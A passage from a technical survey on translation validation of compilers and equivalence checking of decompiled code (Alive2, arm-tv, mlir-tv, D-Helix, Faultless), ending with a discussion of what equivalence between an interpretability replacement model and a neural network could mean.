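Alive2 copies out a fixed number of iterations of each loop and excludes any run that would need more, so it never detects a bug that appears only in later iterations. For the summing loop in the previous section, the simulation relation covers every $n$, but unrolling covers only small values. The number of copies needed depends on the optimisation. Lopes, Lee and colleagues recommend at least two, to cover the jump back to the start of the loop, but an optimisation that handles 32 iterations at once needs 64, to cover two rounds of the new loop. More copies make larger formulas. When Lopes, Lee and colleagues raised the number on LLVM's own tests, the running time rose and the number of proofs fell, because more checks ran out of time or memory. A neural network usually has a fixed number of layers, so the natural bound for it is a region of inputs instead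 of a number of iterations.

The bound on memory follows from the bound on loops. Once a function has no loops, Alive2 can count the separate blocks of memory the function could touch and represent each by a short number. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, explains that this count hides no bugs beyond those the loop bound already hides. Other simplifications in the scheme could hide more. For example, the model puts a function's own memory in one half of the address space and everything else in the other half, and it covers only short inputs to library functions such as the one that measures the length of a string. Lee, Kim and colleagues judged that LLVM was very unlikely to make an error that only these simplifications would hide, since the compiler is not designed to evade the checker.

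Alive2 also checks one function at a time. It treats a call to another function as an unknown operation that may return anything and change memory, and requires only that the two versions' calls correspond. If every optimisation stays inside a function, checking each function is enough to check the whole program. But many optimisations involve more than one function, such as inlining, which copies one function's code into another. Alive2 cannot check these, so it misses any bugs in them.

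The remaining limit is time. Lopes, Lee and colleagues ran Alive2 while LLVM compiled five ordinary programs, including the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite, and gave each call to Z3 one minute and one gigabyte of memory. The totals for the function pairs that LLVM had changed are:

| Outcome | Function pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 5,364 | 22% |
| Counterexample | 84 | 0.3% |
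| Out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

Alive2 reached a verdict on only about half of the pairs it could process. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. Most of the 84 counterexamples arose because LLVM was replacing "if $x$ then $y$, else false" with "$x$ and $y$". If $x$ is false and $y$ is poison, the first gives false and the second gives poison.

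### Missed bugs in exchange for few false alarms

These limits are partly deliberate. Lopes, Lee and colleagues aimed for no false alarms, even where that meant missing bugs. As with Necula's validator, people have to look into each report, so every false alarm would take up someone's time.

Alive2 usually treats an operation it does not model as one that could do anything, and marks every part of the formula that comes from it. If Z3 finds a counterexample, Alive2 checks whether the counterexample depends on a marked part. If it doesn't, the bug is real whatever the operation does. Otherwise, Alive2 reports no error and lists the unsupported features that prevented a proof.

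To see how many bugs this policy misses, they randomly chose 36 reports of incorrect optimisations that other people had made public. Alive2 caught 29. Five of the seven misses occurred because its simplified memory model assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables. Another bug needed about $2^{16}$ loop iterations to appear, and the last involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 does not support. When they edited the tests to get around these limits, Alive2 found all but one of the missed bugs, and the check for the remaining one had not finished after an hour.

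A pass from Alive2 is therefore good evidence of correctness but does not certify it. Alive2 relies on about 23,000 lines of its own unverified C++, some LLVM code for reading programs, and Z3, in which the team found six bugs that could produce wrong answers. Certifying a replacement model would require the opposite policy, one that tolerates false alarms and never passes a false claim.

### Bugs found, and an unclear specification

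About 36,000 of LLVM's unit tests exercise IR transformations. These tests almost always pass, since developers run them constantly, but Alive2 found 121 failures of refinement in them. As Lopes and Regehr explain, a unit test may check only for a particular instruction in the optimised code, whereas Alive2 considers every input. About half of the failures involved undef or poison. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests meant to fail, so Alive2 did not quite meet its goal of no false alarms. The team reported 47 new bugs, leaving out some that developers already knew about, and by publication in 2021 the team or LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them.

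Much of the work went into finding out what the IR was supposed to mean. Alive2 needs an exact rule for each instruction, but LLVM's language reference is written in English. Writing the rules showed that the document was vague in places and that developers had interpreted those places differently. The clearest example is the `select` instruction, which chooses between two values. It had at least five plausible rules for handling poison, and different parts of the compiler relied on several of them, which led to wrong code in real programs. Fixing this required LLVM's developers to agree on a rule, followed by changes to both the document and the compiler. The Alive2 team wrote five patches to the language reference and contributed to three more.

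Lee and colleagues had a similar experience with an attribute that marks a pointer as never null. Under the documented rule, passing a null pointer with this attribute was undefined behaviour, but LLVM also added the attribute to pointers that might be poison, which the rule did not allow. The developers accepted a milder rule, under which a null pointer becomes poison.

In these cases, people had to decide what counted as correct before a checker could determine whether the compiler met that standard. The same is likely to happen with replacement models, where researchers have not yet had to state exactly which differences from the network they would accept.

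### Checking machine code

Alive2 covers LLVM's middle stages but not the backend, which turns IR into machine code for a particular processor. Berger and colleagues extended it to the backend for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set used in most phones. Their tool, arm-tv, must compare programs in two different languages, and it does this by translating the machine code back into LLVM IR, a step known as lifting. It works in four steps:

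1. LLVM's backend compiles a function to AArch64 code.
2. arm-tv lifts that code back to IR.
3. LLVM's own optimiser simplifies the lifted code.
4. A modified Alive2 checks that the result refines the original function.

The first three steps should each be refinements, and refinements compose, so a failure in step 4 means that at least one of them went wrong. Without step 3, the lifted code would be very long because arm-tv has to recreate the processor's registers and stack in IR. In one example, a two-instruction function became 313 instructions before simplification. But step 3 also makes LLVM's optimiser part of the trusted base. A few alarms came from optimiser bugs, and in principle such a bug could also hide an error in the backend.

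Lifting must also preserve refinement. ARM's division instruction returns zero when the divisor is zero, but LLVM's division is undefined in that case, so a lifter that replaced one with the other would add undefined behaviour that the machine code does not have. arm-tv therefore tests for the undefined cases first, which turns one ARM instruction into nine in LLVM. Before writing their own lifter, Berger and colleagues tried several public ones, none of which preserved refinement.

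They wrote rules for about 1,400 instructions by hand from ARM's manual and derived a second set automatically from ARM's machine-readable specification. Testing exposed many bugs in the handwritten rules and very few in the derived ones. After some work on efficiency, the derived rules were almost as fast to check as the handwritten ones, which suggests that a manufacturer's formal specification is worth using where one exists.

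arm-tv found 45 new bugs that produced wrong code, and LLVM's developers have fixed 39 of them. One concerned a program that loads a vector of 16 bytes from memory, replaces the byte at position $i$, and stores the vector again. The backend reduced this to a single instruction that writes one byte at $i$ places past the start. That is correct for $i$ from 0 to 15. For larger $i$, LLVM makes the new vector poison, so the 16 bytes in memory may end up with any contents, but the machine code wrote somewhere else entirely. The repaired code reduces $i$ modulo 16 before it writes.

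Berger and colleagues found most of these bugs by running arm-tv on randomly generated or altered programs. They found none in SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmark programs, but arm-tv ran out of time on 40% of the functions there, compared with 3.1% for LLVM's unit tests. Functions in real programs are larger and use pointers more heavily, and arm-tv has trouble even with medium-sized functions.

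A check with arm-tv also exposed an unwritten rule about how a caller should pad a one-bit argument to fill a register. LLVM has two methods for choosing AArch64 instructions, and they followed different conventions. arm-tv used one method's convention and flagged the other method as wrong. After a discussion, LLVM's developers chose the other method's convention, so Berger and colleagues changed their tool. They say they still have no complete list of the properties arm-tv should check.

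### Compilers for neural networks

Some compilers take a neural network as input and represent it as a computation graph, whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication and whose edges carry tensors (arrays of numbers). To make the network run faster, the compiler merges operations, reorders them, or changes how the tensors are laid out in memory. A bug here can silently change the network's predictions.

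In 2022 a validator called mlir-tv applied Alive2's approach to MLIR, a compiler framework used by TensorFlow and other machine-learning software. The main difficulty is floating-point arithmetic. A solver that models it exactly has to represent every bit of every operation, which quickly becomes too slow for networks.

mlir-tv avoids most of this work by treating an operation such as addition as an unknown function. Suppose the original program adds a matrix $A$ to the transpose of $B$, and the compiled one does the same with a loop. In both, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\text{add}(A_{ij}, B_{ji})$. The two are equal whatever "add" does, so the solver never needs to know how floating-point addition works. One arbitrary position also stands for all the others, so for operations that work entry by entry, large tensors cost no more to check than single numbers. Where a rewrite relies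 on a property of addition, mlir-tv builds the property in. To allow the operands to change places, for instance, it represents $x + y$ as the bitwise "and" of $g(x, y)$ and $g(y, x)$, where $g$ is an unknown function. The result is the same in either order.

If the two programs agree for every possible "add", they agree for the real one. If they don't, the solver may have picked an "add" that behaves nothing like real addition, so a rejection can be a false alarm. mlir-tv then tries again with a more detailed model. Its policy of risking false alarms is the reverse of Alive2's and closer to what a certificate requires, although it limited tensors of unknown size to 100 in some tests and may have missed bugs there.

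mlir-tv's proofs can also rest on idealised arithmetic. Machine-learning compilers often reorder long sums to save time, even though rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order. mlir-tv can accept this by treating two sums of the same numbers as equal, so a validated network may still give slightly different outputs after compilation.

On MLIR's unit tests, which contain 2,467 pairs of functions, mlir-tv validated 433 and failed or timed out on 16, leaving most without a verdict. It found real errors, including MLIR's simplification of $x + 0$ to $x$, which is wrong when $x$ is negative zero, a separate value in floating-point arithmetic. mlir-tv's developers also checked seven stages in the compilation of three small networks, after splitting them into functions of about ten instructions each. Every stage passed for a text classifier. For two image classifiers, SqueezeNet and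 MobileNet, the last two stages failed because they used unsupported operations.

*Axon* (2026) describes an optimiser for tensor programs that checks each change it makes with an SMT solver. To swap two neighbouring operations, the optimiser builds the swapped version and has the solver compare it with the original, if necessary using algebraic laws such as $ab + ac = a(b + c)$, which holds exactly for real numbers but only approximately for floating-point numbers. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) deals with networks that are too large for one machine, where software splits each matrix across several machines and combines the partial results. It proposes putting the original graph and the split graph into one e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. A program applies rewrite rules until the two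 outputs are in the same group, which proves that they are equal, or until no rule adds anything new.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses a harder case, where two software frameworks implement the same model with different operations and differently shaped graphs. A fixed list of rules may not be enough for this, so its method searches for new rules during the check. The paper also contrasts proofs with TTrace, a testing tool that runs both versions of a network, compares their intermediate tensors, and estimates how much difference rounding alone could cause. TTrace provides only empirical evidence, much like the agreement measures for replacement models, but unlike them, it has a principled basis for its tolerance.

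All of these checks are feasible because the two graphs are supposed to compute the same function and share most of their structure. The compiler changes the graph in small steps, each of which follows from a few known rules. Both graphs use the same weights, so the checker can treat the weights as unknown symbols, and for rewrites of this kind the proof does not depend on their values.

A transcoder has its own weights, usually many more than the layer it imitates, and its outputs are close to the layer's only because it was trained to match them. No rule of algebra turns one computation into the other, so the agreement depends on the specific weights. A checker would therefore have to reason about the actual numbers in both models and prove that their outputs are close rather than equal.

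## Equivalence checks on decompiled code by symbolic execution

The compiler checks described so far work partly because a compiler changes a program in small, known steps. Decompiled code is harder to check and a closer parallel to a replacement model. Machine code lacks the program's variable names, most of its types and some of its structure, so a decompiler has to infer them. Traditional decompilers use hand-written rules, while neural decompilers use machine-learning models to predict readable C, often by rewriting a traditional decompiler's output. Symbolic execution is the usual way to compare decompiled code with the original.

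### Comparing two functions on unknown inputs

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown inputs, instead of on specific values. If a function adds 1 to its argument $x$, the executor records the result as $x + 1$. At a branch that depends on $x$, it follows both sides and records the condition for taking each one. Each path through the function ends with a path condition, which describes the inputs that lead there, and a list of effects. The effects are the value returned, any changes to memory that the caller can see, and any calls to other functions.

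To compare a function in machine code with its decompiled version, a checker proceeds as follows:

1. It runs both functions symbolically and collects their path conditions and effects.
2. It aligns the two sides, giving corresponding arguments the same unknown and pairing up the calls.
3. It builds a formula that is true of an input exactly when the effects differ, and sends it to an SMT solver.

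As with Alive2, any input that satisfies the formula is a counterexample. If no input satisfies it, the functions agree on every input, provided that the checker models both correctly.

Suppose a program tests whether an unsigned 32-bit number $x$ is less than 10, and the decompiler wrongly declares $x$ as signed:

```
Machine code                 Decompiled C

    cmp  edi, 10             int f(int x) {
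    jb   small                   if (x < 10)
    mov  eax, 0                      return 1;
    ret                          return 0;
small:                       }
    mov  eax, 1
    ret
```

The instruction `jb` jumps if the first number is below the second when both are read as unsigned. C compares two values of type `int` as signed numbers. Write $<_u$ for the unsigned comparison and $<_s$ for the signed one. Each function has two paths:

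| Returns | Condition in the machine code | Condition in the C code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x <_u 10$ | $x <_s 10$ |
| 0 | $x \ge_u 10$ | $x \ge_s 10$ |

Neither function writes to memory or calls anything, so only the return values can differ. They differ when

$$(x <_u 10 \,\wedge\, x \ge_s 10) \;\vee\; (x \ge_u 10 \,\wedge\, x <_s 10).$$

The first half has no solution, because the numbers from 0 to 9 are the same under both readings. The second half does, and the solver can return $x$ = 0xFFFFFFFF, in which all 32 bits are 1. Read as unsigned, this is 4,294,967,295, so the machine code returns 0. Read as signed, it is −1, so the C code returns 1. Any number whose top bit is 1 is also a solution, so the functions disagree on half of all inputs. Testing every number from zero to a million would reveal no difference. If the decompiler declares $x$ as unsigned, the formula has no solution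 and the check passes.

### D-Helix and the rules inside a decompiler

In *D-Helix* (2024), Zou, Khan and colleagues applied this method to two widely used decompilers, Ghidra and angr. Both lift machine code into an intermediate representation, then apply heuristic rules (151 in Ghidra and 41 in angr) to make it more readable. D-Helix treats the lifted code as correct. It compiles the decompiled C back into an intermediate representation, symbolically executes both this and the lifted code, and uses a solver to search for an input on which they return different values.

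The first obstacle is that decompiled C often doesn't compile, mostly because of missing or wrong types. Clang could compile only 24.9% of the functions Ghidra produced and 29.1% of angr's. D-Helix puts each function in its own file and uses the compiler's error messages to repair it, in at most ten rounds. This raised the shares to 72.4% for Ghidra and 45.0% for angr. The functions it could not repair never reached the solver. They probably include some of the worst translations, since most had badly recovered types or structures. The repairs can also introduce errors, because D-Helix gives a variable with no known type a default type and value.

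Zou and colleagues ran D-Helix on 2,004 binaries and object files from eight open-source projects, including curl, OpenSSL and FFmpeg. It reported differences in 443 of the 36,628 functions it finished comparing from Ghidra (about 1%) and 4,071 of the 15,877 from angr (about 26%). These differences came from 25 distinct bugs, 17 of them previously unknown.

D-Helix also tries to trace each error to a rule. It switches rules on and off, decompiles the function again, and repeats the check until the two versions agree. With 151 rules there are $2^{151}$ combinations, so it starts with any that have already fixed another function, then tries single rules, then pairs.

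One of the bugs it traced resembles the worked example. The original program compared a character with 128, but Ghidra's output compared it with −128, and the error arose in three steps:

1. The lifted code contained the test $128 \le x$. One rule rewrote this as $127 < x$, which means the same.
2. A second rule stored 127 in 8 bits instead of 32, because it fits, and in doing so lost track of whether the number was signed.
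3. A later pass reversed the branch, which turned $127 < x$ into $x < 128$. As a signed 8-bit number, the bit pattern for 128 means −128.

No signed 8-bit number is below −128, so that branch could never run in the decompiled version. Turning off either of the first two rules fixes the output.

Switching rules repaired 72 of Ghidra's 443 functions. The errors in those 72 came from seven bugs, and the Ghidra developers' fixes confirmed that D-Helix had found the cause of six of them. For angr, the existing rules repaired no functions, because the errors lay in other parts of its code. Correcting a replacement model poses a similar problem, because a counterexample doesn't show which feature or weight is responsible.

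### Paths, loops and calls

The number of paths can double at every branch. A function with 30 independent branches has about a billion paths, and a loop whose length depends on the input has no fixed number of paths. This path explosion is the usual objection to symbolic execution. If analyzing a function takes longer than a set limit, two minutes by default, D-Helix stops following any branch instruction after its second execution and inserts a return. It then misses errors that appear only in later iterations of a loop, as Alive2 does.

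D-Helix also simplifies function calls. It analyzes each function without the code of the functions called inside it, so it treats every call as returning the sum of the lowest bytes of its arguments. The result still depends partly on the arguments, which often exposes a missing one. But the sum is the same in any order, so D-Helix can't detect when a decompiler swaps two integer arguments. It also compares only return values, so it would miss a wrong write to memory that never affects them.

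It can also miss an error that appears in its models of both the original and the decompiled code. D-Helix uses the decompiler's count of the arguments that a called function takes. If that count is wrongly zero, D-Helix omits the arguments from both models, and they match. Zou and colleagues inspected a sample of 200 functions per decompiler by hand and found that this caused every missed error. The check's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was about 97% on the sample.

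Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DecompileBench*, argue that symbolic execution fails on real programs because of path explosion, and that ordinary unit tests miss effects on memory and global variables. They propose checking at run time instead. For each of 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs, they replace the original function with its decompiled version, run the whole program on stored inputs, and count how often every branch in the program goes each way. The decompiled function passes only if all the counts match those of the original program.

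On average over five optimisation settings, 41.8% of functions decompiled by Hex-Rays, a leading commercial decompiler, passed this check, and another 41.7% did not compile. Only 20.0% passed for MLM, a language model specialised for decompilation, although another language model rated its code far more readable. The language models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

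This method avoids path explosion because each run follows a single path, and it includes the whole program, with its calls and global variables. It still tests only chosen inputs, much like swapping a transcoder into a network and measuring the output. A function that returns a wrong number also passes if no later branch depends on that number, because the branch counts still match.

Symbolic execution seems able to handle most single functions. In D-Helix, the solver timed out on fewer than 1% of the functions it tried, partly because the tool cut off loops. Whole programs are a much more serious problem. One 100 MiB FFmpeg binary took 14 days, and Zou and colleagues excluded everything above 30 MiB.

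### Faultless and neural decompilers

The most recent work of this kind, *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, September 2026), describes a validator for C code written by a neural decompiler. The validator compares this code with a traditional decompiler's output for the same function. The traditional output is hard to read but more dependable, so the validator uses it in place of the binary.

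Faultless limits path explosion by merging the states of two paths where they meet again. The merged state uses expressions of the form "if this condition holds, then this value, otherwise that one". The number of states then no longer doubles at every branch, but the formulas get longer.

It handles loops by induction, much like the simulation relation for the summing loop. It uses a fresh unknown for each changing variable's value in an arbitrary iteration, so the proof covers any number of iterations. It requires each loop in one function to correspond to one loop in the other, a condition that fails if the compiler has unrolled or restructured a loop and the neural decompiler has undone the change.

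Faultless also handles calls more carefully than D-Helix does. It gives each call an unknown result, and treats two calls as the same only if their arguments match in order, the memory the arguments point to matches, and both calls happen under the same conditions. It starts with calls and loops that depend only on the function's inputs, then uses each proven match to try to match the calls and loops that depend on it.

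The names of called functions may differ, as long as they correspond one to one. In one example, the language model GPT-5.5 replaced a call to a lookup function with a direct array access, which skipped checks that the lookup function performs. Faultless reported the missing call, and the model restored it.

Dramko and colleagues measured how often Faultless accepts correct code with a dataset called Realtype. They compared original C functions with the output of a traditional decompiler, pairs that should nearly always be equivalent. After they removed functions with unsupported features, 1,565 of 2,229 remained. The results for unoptimised code were:

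| Outcome | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 805 | 51.4% |
| Not proved | 495 | 31.6% |
| Crashed | 265 | 16.9% |

For optimised code, the share proved fell to between 43% and 45%. Codealign, the earlier tool used for comparison, proved at most 7% at any setting. Of 30 rejections examined by hand, four were real decompiler errors, 17 came from bugs or gaps in the software and the data, and nine reflected limits of the method. One typical obstacle is that decompiled code packs several values into one. The string "aby" can appear as the integer 7955041, which has the same bytes, but Faultless treats one side as four characters and the other as one number.

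A second experiment measured false acceptances. It used 881 functions from ExeBench, a dataset that comes with unit tests, and compared the verdicts of Faultless on a neural decompiler's predictions with the test results:

| | Faultless accepts | Faultless rejects | Faultless crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 525 | 81 | 168 |
| Tests fail | 6 | 70 | 31 |

Dramko and colleagues report that Faultless agreed with the unit tests 87.2% of the time, but this excludes the 199 crashes. Faultless gave the same verdict as the tests on 67.5% of all 881 functions. Most of its 81 rejections of functions that passed the tests are false alarms, but a few may be correct because unit tests can miss errors.

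One of the six false acceptances was due to a fault in the test, which leaves five. Dramko and colleagues emphasise that this is fewer than 1% of all the functions. The rate among functions that were actually wrong is more useful for deciding whether to trust the checker. Faultless gave a verdict on 75 of these and accepted five, or one in 15.

Faultless is therefore not sound in its present form, though it is designed to be. Four of the five errors occurred because Faultless can fail to track what a loop writes through a moving pointer. For example, it would accept a function that sets every value in a linked list to 0 as equivalent to one that sets them all to 1. Dramko and colleagues consider all the known gaps fixable.

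Faultless permits other differences by design. It ignores the order of calls, so a function that prints "a" then "b" matches one that prints "b" then "a". In the experiments, it also treated integers as unlimited in size unless a function used bitwise operations, to avoid rejections over imprecise types. That setting would probably hide the signed comparison in the worked example, since both sides would then test whether $x < 10$.

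Faultless finished 90.1% of the Realtype comparisons in under one second, but half of the functions in that dataset have about 14 lines or fewer.

Dramko and colleagues then used Faultless on code from GPT-5.5, this time excluding crashes from the scores. Faultless accepted 73.5% of the model's functions for unoptimised code when the prompt included neighbouring functions. When they returned each rejected function to the model with an error message and allowed up to three retries, the acceptance rate rose to 92.1%. Some of the changes were corrections, but the model often copied the traditional decompiler's output, for instance replacing a readable field access such as `root->left` with raw pointer arithmetic. Agreement with the original source rose only from 55.9% to 58.2%.

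Training a replacement model to pass an equivalence check will probably push it towards copying the original network, including the unreadable parts, because copying is the surest way to match the network's behaviour. The check therefore needs to be paired with a separate measure of readability.

### Proofs that start from the machine code

D-Helix relies on a lifter and Faultless relies on a traditional decompiler, so neither would detect errors those tools make in translating the binary. Two other projects address this translation step.

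*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) checks the compiled binary of the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose 9,500 lines of C already had a machine-checked proof of correctness. That proof assumed that GCC had compiled the C correctly. To remove this assumption, Sewell, Myreen and Klein used a formal model of the ARM processor's instructions to decompile the binary into functions in mathematical logic. These functions are much harder to read than C, but they have an exact meaning. The C code also had a formal meaning, and SMT solvers proved automatically that the binary refines it.

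As with CompCert's theorem, everything already proved about the C code therefore also holds for the binary. Sewell and colleagues covered every function in the earlier proof, but left out the assembly routines and the memory accesses that control hardware. The proof worked for seL4 binaries compiled with an unmodified GCC 4.5.1 at optimisation level 1, and for most of seL4 at level 2.

SMT solvers remained in the trusted base. The team had put the problem in a form that suited certain very fast solvers, which raised the question of whether those solvers were correct. A follow-up, *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014), set out to repeat the result with the most dependable tools available.

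The second project checks the lifters themselves. Lifters are hard to write because modern processors have a huge number of instructions and their manuals are often ambiguous. In *Scalable Validation of Binary Lifters*, Dasgupta, Dinesh and colleagues (2020) tested McSema, a tool that lifts x86-64 machine code to LLVM's intermediate representation. They built a second, simpler lifter that assembles its translation from separate pieces, and compared its output with McSema's. If the two are equivalent, McSema's translation is correct; otherwise, its translation of the function may contain a bug.

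Researchers validating a lifter proved 2,254 of 2,348 functions from an LLVM benchmark collection correct, or 96%. That is a much higher share than Faultless reaches, but the task is easier because a lifter stays close to the machine code and doesn't try to make it readable.

Later work has extended such proofs to larger programs. *Formally Verified Lifting of C-Compiled x86-64 Binaries* (2022) covers about 400,000 instructions of the Xen hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine. Its method produces the lifted code and a list of statements for a proof assistant to check. If they all hold, the lifted code is correct under assumptions that the method also lists. A certificate for a replacement model would need something similar, so that another party could re-check the claim and see what it assumes.

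### What an accepted function certifies

When a sound checker accepts a decompiled function, the function matches the checker's model of the binary in every effect the checker compares. In the seL4 proof, that model is a formal description of the processor. In D-Helix, it is the lifter's output, and the only effect compared is the return value.

An equivalence check does not test whether names are accurate. In the GPT-5.5 example, the model named the function `hash_table_lookup`, a good guess at the original `hash_find`. Faultless would have accepted the same code under the name `delete_user`, because it only requires names to be consistent. Gao and colleagues mention a function that computes an MD5 hash but that a decompiler presents as computing a different hash, SHA-256. An equivalence check will pass such code if only the name and comments are wrong.

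An equivalence check verifies types only where they affect behaviour. Whether $x$ is signed matters for the test $x < 10$ but not for $x = 10$, so a check on the second test would accept $x$ declared as either signed or unsigned. GPT-5.5 often inserted meaningless padding into a data structure to put the fields it needed in the right places, and the resulting code could pass even though the structure looked different from the original.

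Passing the equivalence check also does not show that the decompiled code has the original program's structure, because many different C programs have the same behaviour. For example, if the compiler merged two functions into one, the original split cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

Replacement models depend even more on names, because people read a transcoder through the labels on its features. An equivalence check between the transcoder and the network's layer would show that their outputs agree, but the labels would still need separate evidence.

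## What it could mean for a replacement model to be equivalent to a network

A checker for decompiled code compares effects that its designers chose, such as return values or function calls. Anyone who checks a replacement model similarly has to choose what to compare and how much difference to allow. A claim of equivalence therefore needs a relation that the two models' outputs must satisfy and a domain, the set of inputs on which the relation must hold.

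### Relations and domains

Let $f(x)$ be the list of scores that the network gives to the possible outputs on input $x$, with $f_i(x)$ the score of output $i$, and let $g$ be the replacement model. The common relations are:

| Relation | Condition on an input $x$ |
|---|---|
| Exact equality | $f(x) = g(x)$ |
| Epsilon-equivalence | $\max_i \lvert f_i(x) - g_i(x) \rvert \le \varepsilon$ |
| Top-1 agreement | $\arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i g_i(x)$ |

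The domain $S$ can be every input the network accepts, a finite list $\{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, or a region, such as all $x$ whose entries are within $r$ of those of a chosen point $x_0$. For these domains, the claim is usually that the relation holds for every $x$ in $S$.

If the domain is a probability distribution, the claim can allow exceptions. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, give the standard definition. They studied attackers who reconstruct a secret network by querying it, and they needed to say how close the copy was. For networks with a single output number, $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on $S$ if

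$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,\lvert f(x) - g(x) \rvert \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The number $\delta$ limits how often the difference may exceed $\varepsilon$, but not by how much. With $\delta = 0.001$, one input in a thousand could have an error of any size.

Even a tiny $\delta$ can matter. For a network with 210 parameters, Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier extraction method produced a copy within about 0.0008 of the original on all but a billionth of inputs. Covering every input ($\delta = 0$) required a tolerance of about 0.09, which is 120 times as large.

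A claim can allow exceptions to the other relations too. Mao and colleagues found 98.7% agreement on 50 prompts for each stage of their task, which is an estimate of top-1 agreement with $\delta$ of about 0.013. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) covers attackers who see only the network's chosen label. It adds a fixed positive constant $c$ to the definition, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the label.

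For a language model, an equivalence claim must also specify whether the output is one token or a whole answer. Suppose two models always pick their top token, and they agree on the next token 99% of the time. If disagreements were independent across tokens, the models would produce the same 100-token answer only about 37% of the time.

### Small differences that change the choice

A small tolerance doesn't guarantee the same decision, and a large difference doesn't imply a different one. Here are two examples with two possible outputs:

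| Network's scores | Replacement's scores | Largest difference | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.00, 1.95) | (1.97, 1.98) | 0.03 | changes |
| (10, 0) | (6, 0) | 4 | stays the same |

Whether a replacement within $\varepsilon$ can change the top-1 choice depends on the margin, the gap between the network's highest score and its second highest. The replacement could lower the highest score by $\varepsilon$ and raise the second highest by $\varepsilon$, which narrows the gap by $2\varepsilon$. Epsilon-equivalence therefore guarantees top-1 agreement on any input where the margin is more than $2\varepsilon$. In the first example the margin is 0.05 and $2\varepsilon$ is 0.06, so the choice can change. In the second the margin is 10 and $2\varepsilon$ is 8, so every replacement within 4 makes the same choice.

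Top-1 agreement is a strict requirement over a continuous region. If the network's top-ranked output changes somewhere inside the region, the replacement's must change in exactly the same place, or the two will disagree on the inputs in between.

The appropriate relation depends on how people use the scores. In the first example, the network gives the first output a probability of 51.2% and the replacement gives it 49.8%. Someone who samples from these probabilities would barely notice, but someone who always takes the top output would see a different answer. In the second example, the top output stays the same, but the probability of the other output rises 54-fold, from about 0.005% to 0.25%. That could matter if the other output is harmful and the model runs millions of times.

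Comparing raw scores can also be too strict. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a check on raw scores would report a difference of 100. Anyone claiming equivalence should state whether the claim concerns scores, probabilities or choices.

### Exact equality

Nearly every current replacement model would fail a test of exact equality, since the agreement figures in use today all imply that outputs differ on some inputs. *DifFRACT* describes its replacement for an image generator as not bit-exact. The replacement's images keep the composition and object placement but differ in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

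For many networks, no amount of training would make a transcoder exactly equal to the MLP it replaces. A transcoder that uses TopK is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear function plus a constant. The language models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied have gated MLPs, which multiply two computed vectors entry by entry, so their outputs generally curve. A curved function can't equal a linear one throughout a region, however small. A larger dictionary gives more pieces and a closer fit, but not equality.

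*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) calls two networks functionally equivalent if $f(x) = g(x)$ for all inputs $x$. It notes that reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Exact equality of functions is a realistic goal for compilers and for copies of a network, but not for a readable approximation.

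### No specification of allowed differences

The language standard defines which differences count as errors for both compiler and validator authors. For instance, it allows any result after undefined behaviour. Compiler researchers therefore do not have to invent their own tolerances.

A network has no specification, and nothing marks some of its outputs as unimportant. The goal of training can't serve as one. If a replacement model predicted text better than the network, it would be a worse replacement, because it would hide the network's mistakes.

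Researchers could write a specification for a particular use. One possibility, modelled on refinement, is to accept any output that the network itself rated nearly as highly as its favourite:

$$A_f(x) = \{\, i : f_i(x) \ge \max_j f_j(x) - \tau \,\}.$$

The replacement passes on $x$ if its top choice is in $A_f(x)$. With $\tau = 0.1$, both examples in the table pass, including the one in which the choice changes, because the two choices were nearly tied in the original network. Like refinement, the relation is one-directional. The replacement may pick any output that is nearly tied for the network's top choice, but it must match the network when one output is clearly ahead.

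Someone would still have to choose $\tau$, and one value might not suit every input. A safety researcher might accept any of several synonyms in ordinary text but no change in whether the network refuses a dangerous request. Such choices are hard to settle in advance, as LLVM's developers found with their language reference. Interpretability is at an earlier stage, and Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

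### Equal outputs from different computations

All the relations so far concern outputs, but people usually study a replacement model to learn how the network works. Two sorting programs can give the same output on every input while using different algorithms. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting to introduce the worry that a transcoder might match a layer's outputs through a different mechanism. It is an informal note from Anthropic, and Olah asks readers to treat its results as preliminary.

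Olah's network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) = \lvert x_i \rvert, \qquad \text{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly, as about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that recognises $p$ and produces $p$:

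$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The network does not treat $p$ specially. The transcoder learned this feature because training favours few active features, and on $p$ one feature can replace three. The ordinary features for those three numbers shifted and no longer respond to $p$. Olah found that such features depend on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly training favours sparsity.

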